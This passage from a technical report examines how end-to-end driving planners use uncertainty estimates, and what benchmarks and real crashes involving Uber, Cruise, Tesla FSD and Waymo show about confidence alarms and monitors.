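### Giving uncertainty to the planner

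Engineers can also pass uncertainty to the planner without raising an alarm. *UniUncer* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for both road users and the map. For each point on an object or lane line, the network predicts a position μ and a scale b for how far off that position might be. The hidden side of a parked van, for example, gets a larger b than the visible side. The planner receives both μ and b. A gate also uses the current uncertainty to adjust how much the planner relies on past information, such as the car's earlier speed.

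Gao and colleagues added the road-user part and the gate to DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end planner, and tested it on the hardest part of the NavsimV2 benchmark. Its overall score, which combines safety, progress and comfort, rose 10.8%, from 25.9 to 28.7. Uncertainty estimates alone raised it to 26.7, and the gate added the other 2.0 points. They did not test a gate without uncertainty, so some of the gain may come from handling past information better.

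NavsimV2 is only partly closed-loop. It tests the planner on rendered views from alternative positions, without letting errors build up over a continuous drive. The score improved from 39.6 to 43.4 in the stage with many artificial, difficult scenes, but fell from 65.5 to 64.1 in the other stage.

The researchers used another planner, SparseDrive, on recorded nuScenes drives. Adding only uncertainty about road users reduced the average path error from 0.61 to 0.57 metres but raised the collision rate from 0.08% to 0.11%, so a path closer to the human driver's was not always safer. The full system lowered the collision rate to 0.07%, a very small improvement on the original 0.08%.

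*UnsDrive* (2026) instead uses uncertainty to choose among candidate paths. On recorded drives, its full system reduced the collision rate by nearly 75%, though two other new components contributed. The same system also performed best in closed-loop tests.

Passing uncertainty to the planner removes the need to choose an alarm threshold and lets the planner respond with a small change of path. But the planner still depends on a good uncertainty estimate. Gao and colleagues model only aleatoric uncertainty, such as noise in an object's measured position, and leave the epistemic uncertainty of unfamiliar scenes to future work.

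## Confident failures in benchmarks and road crashes

When the planner hit a pedestrian in the AutoAgent0 tests, its recorded uncertainty showed a warning too brief to trigger the brakes. But most benchmarks do not log confidence, and the public documents on the road incidents discussed here contain no confidence values. In two of these incidents, a 2018 crash in Tempe and a 2026 school-bus incident in Austin, the car's behaviour suggests that its software had low confidence. In the others, the software's confidence is unknown. When a car drives into danger without a warning, its software may have had high confidence, or it may have registered uncertainty that nobody had connected to an alarm.

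### Vehicles that the planner detected and hit

A planner can hit another vehicle because it failed to detect that vehicle, or because it detected the vehicle and still chose a bad path. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two causes for DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive using NeuroNCAP's staged collisions. DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collision episodes, and SparseDrive in 95.8%.

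A vehicle counts as detected if the planner's own detections included it at least half the time while it was between 5 and 35 metres away. The only confidence threshold is the one built into each model, so a weak detection that passes it counts the same as a strong one. The table divides DiffusionDrive's episodes by detection and outcome.

| Staged collision | Detected, hit | Detected, avoided | Missed, hit | Missed, avoided |
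|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 52.5% | 41.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Vehicle from the side | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| All episodes | 27.8% | 65.3% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

The 95.9% share is 27.8 divided by the sum of 27.8 and 1.2, and it depends only slightly on the definition. Under a definition that required detection 70% of the time, the share was still 89.3% for DiffusionDrive and 92.5% for SparseDrive.

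Overall, DiffusionDrive hit 30% of the vehicles it detected but only 17% of those it didn't detect, because most of the undetected vehicles were stationary and the car avoided them anyway. Among oncoming vehicles, it hit 56% of those it detected and 79% of those it didn't. Detection therefore helped, but the planner often failed to use it.

Retraining supports this diagnosis. Seyam and colleagues froze each model's perception layers and retrained only its planning layers, using 50 generated scenes that each contained a dangerous vehicle and a safe way to avoid it. The collision rate fell from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive and from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive. Since perception had not changed, better planning must have prevented those collisions. However, "planning" failures here may include misjudging the other vehicle's speed or mispredicting where it would go, because the detection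 test does not check for either.

Missed detections may matter more elsewhere. They accounted for a larger share of the predicted collisions on recorded drives in the RiskMonitor study.

Seyam and colleagues did not measure either planner's confidence, so 95.9% is not the share of collisions in which DiffusionDrive was confident. DiffusionDrive scores several candidate paths and follows the one with the highest score, so it might have detected an oncoming car, scored braking and continuing almost equally, and then continued. Researchers could rerun the episodes and record the gap between the two highest scores. If the gap usually narrowed a few seconds before a collision, a confidence alarm could have helped even though the detector was working.

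There is some reason to expect such a signal, because unfamiliar interactions should raise epistemic uncertainty. Seyam and colleagues blame the collisions on training data, since dangerous interactions make up less than 0.03% of real driving time and planners hardly ever train on them. However, in the closest available measurement, on the same simulator, Monte Carlo dropout predicted UniAD's collisions no better than guessing.

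### Ordinary hazards in Safe2Drive

Models with high benchmark scores can also fail on common hazards. In *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) built 100 CARLA scenarios: 75 with roadworks, 10 with pedestrians crossing unexpectedly and 15 with people hidden by buildings or vehicles. They tested two end-to-end models. LEAD uses cameras, lidar and radar, while SimLingo uses only cameras and includes a small language model. The Bench2Drive scores come from the models' publications.

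| Measure | LEAD | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score, Bench2Drive → Safe2Drive | 94.70 → 39.95 | 85.07 → 41.00 |
| Success rate, Bench2Drive → Safe2Drive | 82.1% → 37.0% | 67.3% → 48.0% |
| Routes with a collision, roadworks | 36% | 45% |
| Routes with a collision, crossing pedestrians | 70% | 50% |
| Routes with a collision, hidden people | 60% | 40% |
| SafeDriving Score | 11.85 | 15.27 |

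Sahu and colleagues' SafeDriving Score makes the models look less safe than they were, because it multiplies a safety-adjusted driving score by the share of short driving segments that were smooth. Before that multiplication, the models scored 36.88 and 37.58, close to their ordinary driving scores, so jerky driving explains most of the drop to 11.85 and 15.27. The collision rates are better evidence of danger, although those for crossing pedestrians come from only ten routes per model.

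In one scenario, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. The child was visible in LEAD's camera images 1.2 seconds before impact. LEAD alternated between braking and accelerating, then hit the child at 20.7 km/h. In SimLingo's run, the child was visible 0.65 seconds before impact, and SimLingo hit the child at 35.9 km/h. Sahu and colleagues judged visibility by looking at the recordings, so "visible" does not mean that either model detected the child.

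Confidence was not measured. LEAD's alternation suggests instability, but this is only inferred from the car's movement. For SimLingo, even a perfect alarm when the child first became visible would probably have come too late for the car to stop. If the car was already travelling at about 36 km/h, it covered 6.5 metres in the 0.65 seconds before impact, but it would have needed about 9.6 metres to stop, assuming hard braking after a quarter-second delay. The alarm could still have reduced the impact speed to about 24 km/h, or prevented the collision if the child had run clear in the extra time.

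The two models ran red lights on nine routes between them, seven in clear daylight. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar images, as SelfOracle does, would have had little to detect in those seven cases. It might have been more useful for SimLingo's collisions with fixed objects, which occurred on 48% of stormy-night routes but only 18% of clear-day routes.

### Tempe, 2018: changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains this timeline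 of how the system labelled her and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
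| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its label, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time the woman's label changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. The system never labelled the woman a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

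The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding the woman would have required harder braking than Uber allowed, so the software began a one-second delay called *action suppression*. Uber had introduced the delay to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The operator got no warning when the delay began. An audible alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

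We can only infer the classifier's confidence in this case, because the NTSB's timeline gives labels without probabilities. A label can alternate because two probabilities are nearly equal or because the classifier switches from one confident answer to another. A monitor could still have counted the label changes, and there had been at least five by 2.6 seconds before impact.

An alarm at that point could have been early enough for the car to stop before the impact. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, which left about 0.4 seconds for any delay before braking.

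The calculation does not show that such an alarm would be practical, because labels may also change often for harmless objects. Recordings from the roughly 50,000 trips Uber's fleet had made on this route might have provided a false-alarm rate, but the NTSB report does not include one.

The fallback was also weak, because the operator Uber expected to intervene in an emergency was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking were switched off while Uber's system was driving.

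Uber later corrected the software's prediction by keeping an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and corrected its response by removing action suppression. Neither change added a confidence alarm. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the crash data through a newer version with these and other changes, and reported that it would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing action suppression, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

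### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong fallback

Unlike the Tempe car, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco did respond to an emergency, but with the wrong manoeuvre. Cruise was General Motors' self-driving unit. According to a reconstruction by Carnegie Mellon safety researcher Koopman (2024), a pedestrian crossed against a signal on 2 October 2023 and stopped in traffic. A human driver hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

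Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. The robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman and the other car before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Missed detection therefore does not explain the first collision, which began with another driver's actions.

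The car stopped after hitting her, but its software classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore began to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres), Fortune (2024) reported. She survived with severe injuries.

Two other errors contributed. The software failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, but the system detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track her. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that Exponent found no sensor faults. A monitor that checked only for sensor faults would therefore not have raised an alarm.

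The software's confidence in the side-impact classification is unknown. Exponent's public report is redacted, and the available accounts include the software's conclusions but no probabilities. The software briefly detected the woman's legs, which conflicted with its decision to move, but this does not establish that the classifier was unsure.

A low-confidence alarm would have helped only if it had triggered a different fallback. Pulling over is a standard fallback, and the car did that anyway. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change this response with a software update that would keep them stationary in similar cases, according to Fortune (2023).

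### Tesla's detector for poor visibility

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether a monitor in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, detects poor camera visibility. FSD, which is already in use on public roads, is a driver assistance system that relies only on cameras. The driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. The monitor, called a *degradation detection system*, is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

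NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after reports of four crashes. In March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which is more detailed and covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents that may be related.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the detector failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These crashes are more like the few NeuroNCAP cases where the planners missed the vehicle than the many where they detected it and still hit it. The detector's failures matter because a monitor for impaired perception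 should be most useful in poor visibility.

Tesla began developing an update to the detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, but this does not mean the update would have prevented them. NHTSA's concerns cover both the original and the updated detector.

The detector's confidence values in these crashes are not public, but NHTSA has asked for the information needed to evaluate the detector. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, dated 2 July 2026, the agency asks Tesla how the system identifies poor visibility, giving confidence scores as one possible method. It also asks for the "decision threshold on the confidence value" that triggers each alert, and for the times between an obstruction's first appearance, its recognition and the alert. The agency also asks about counts of correct and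 false alarms, missed cases, and any changes Tesla made to reduce false braking.

A detector that raises a correct alarm in time can still fail if the driver does not notice it. NHTSA's request also covers this problem. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA asked why and whether Tesla tested the effect on safety.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August 2026, and the company may ask the agency to keep them confidential. The investigation appeared to be continuing in October. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* discusses the investigation following a crash on 13 October, in which a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD engaged. They had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played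 a part, so the crash cannot yet count as evidence about the detector.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

A car can also stop correctly and then start again too soon. US drivers must generally stay stopped while a school bus displays flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove past it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that the cars moved on because the software had determined that they might be in the bus's way. A new method of predicting other road users' intentions had introduced the problem.

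Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour but no collisions. It installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. The cars had already reacted to the bus, so the error came after detection, as on NeuroNCAP. The software's confidence in its conclusion is unknown. Waymo left blank the recall form's field for any warning that can occur, but the software may still have had an internal sign of uncertainty.

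NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on another case in which a car showed signs of doubt. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car then drove past, as did five human drivers. Nobody was hurt.

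The question suggests that the software was unsure about the signals, although the findings do not establish whether low confidence or a fixed rule triggered it. Waiting was correct, and the car would have obeyed the law if it had continued to wait. The person who was supposed to resolve the uncertainty made the mistake. The system would have passed in Austin if it had been scored only on whether it raised an alarm.

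On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after the company said the fix was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging but does not prove that the behaviour has stopped, since a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it.

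### Why crash records cannot measure an alarm's value

Crash reports overrepresent failed warnings. Suppose two fleets each get into 1,000 dangerous situations that would end in a crash without an alarm. The first fleet's alarms prevent 950 of the crashes and the second fleet's prevent 50. Investigators would receive 50 reports from the first fleet and 950 from the second. Someone reading them one by one would think both fleets' alarms were equally useless, because every report would describe a crash that the alarms didn't prevent.

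Comparing crash counts would help only if investigators also knew how far each fleet had driven and how often it had encountered danger. Waymo's vehicles were covering about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025. At that rate, the 12 citations over about seven weeks work out to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. This is not the failure rate per school bus encountered, because the vehicles drove most of those miles without encountering one.

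Successful alarms are harder to count. If a car brakes after an alarm and nothing happens, the alarm may have prevented a crash or may have been false. Companies have little reason to publish records of such trips, and regulators seldom investigate them.

The list of crashes may be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not uniformly identify all FSD crashes because of limits in its data and labelling, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. In the San Francisco case, California's motor vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits, stating in part that the company had failed to disclose that its car moved after the first impact. Cruise acknowledged this when it announced the outside reviews.

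To test confidence on road crashes, investigators would need the model's scores from the several seconds before each crash and from uneventful driving on similar roads. Tesla's answers to NHTSA could allow part of this comparison for its visibility detector, but the results will stay private if the agency grants confidential treatment.
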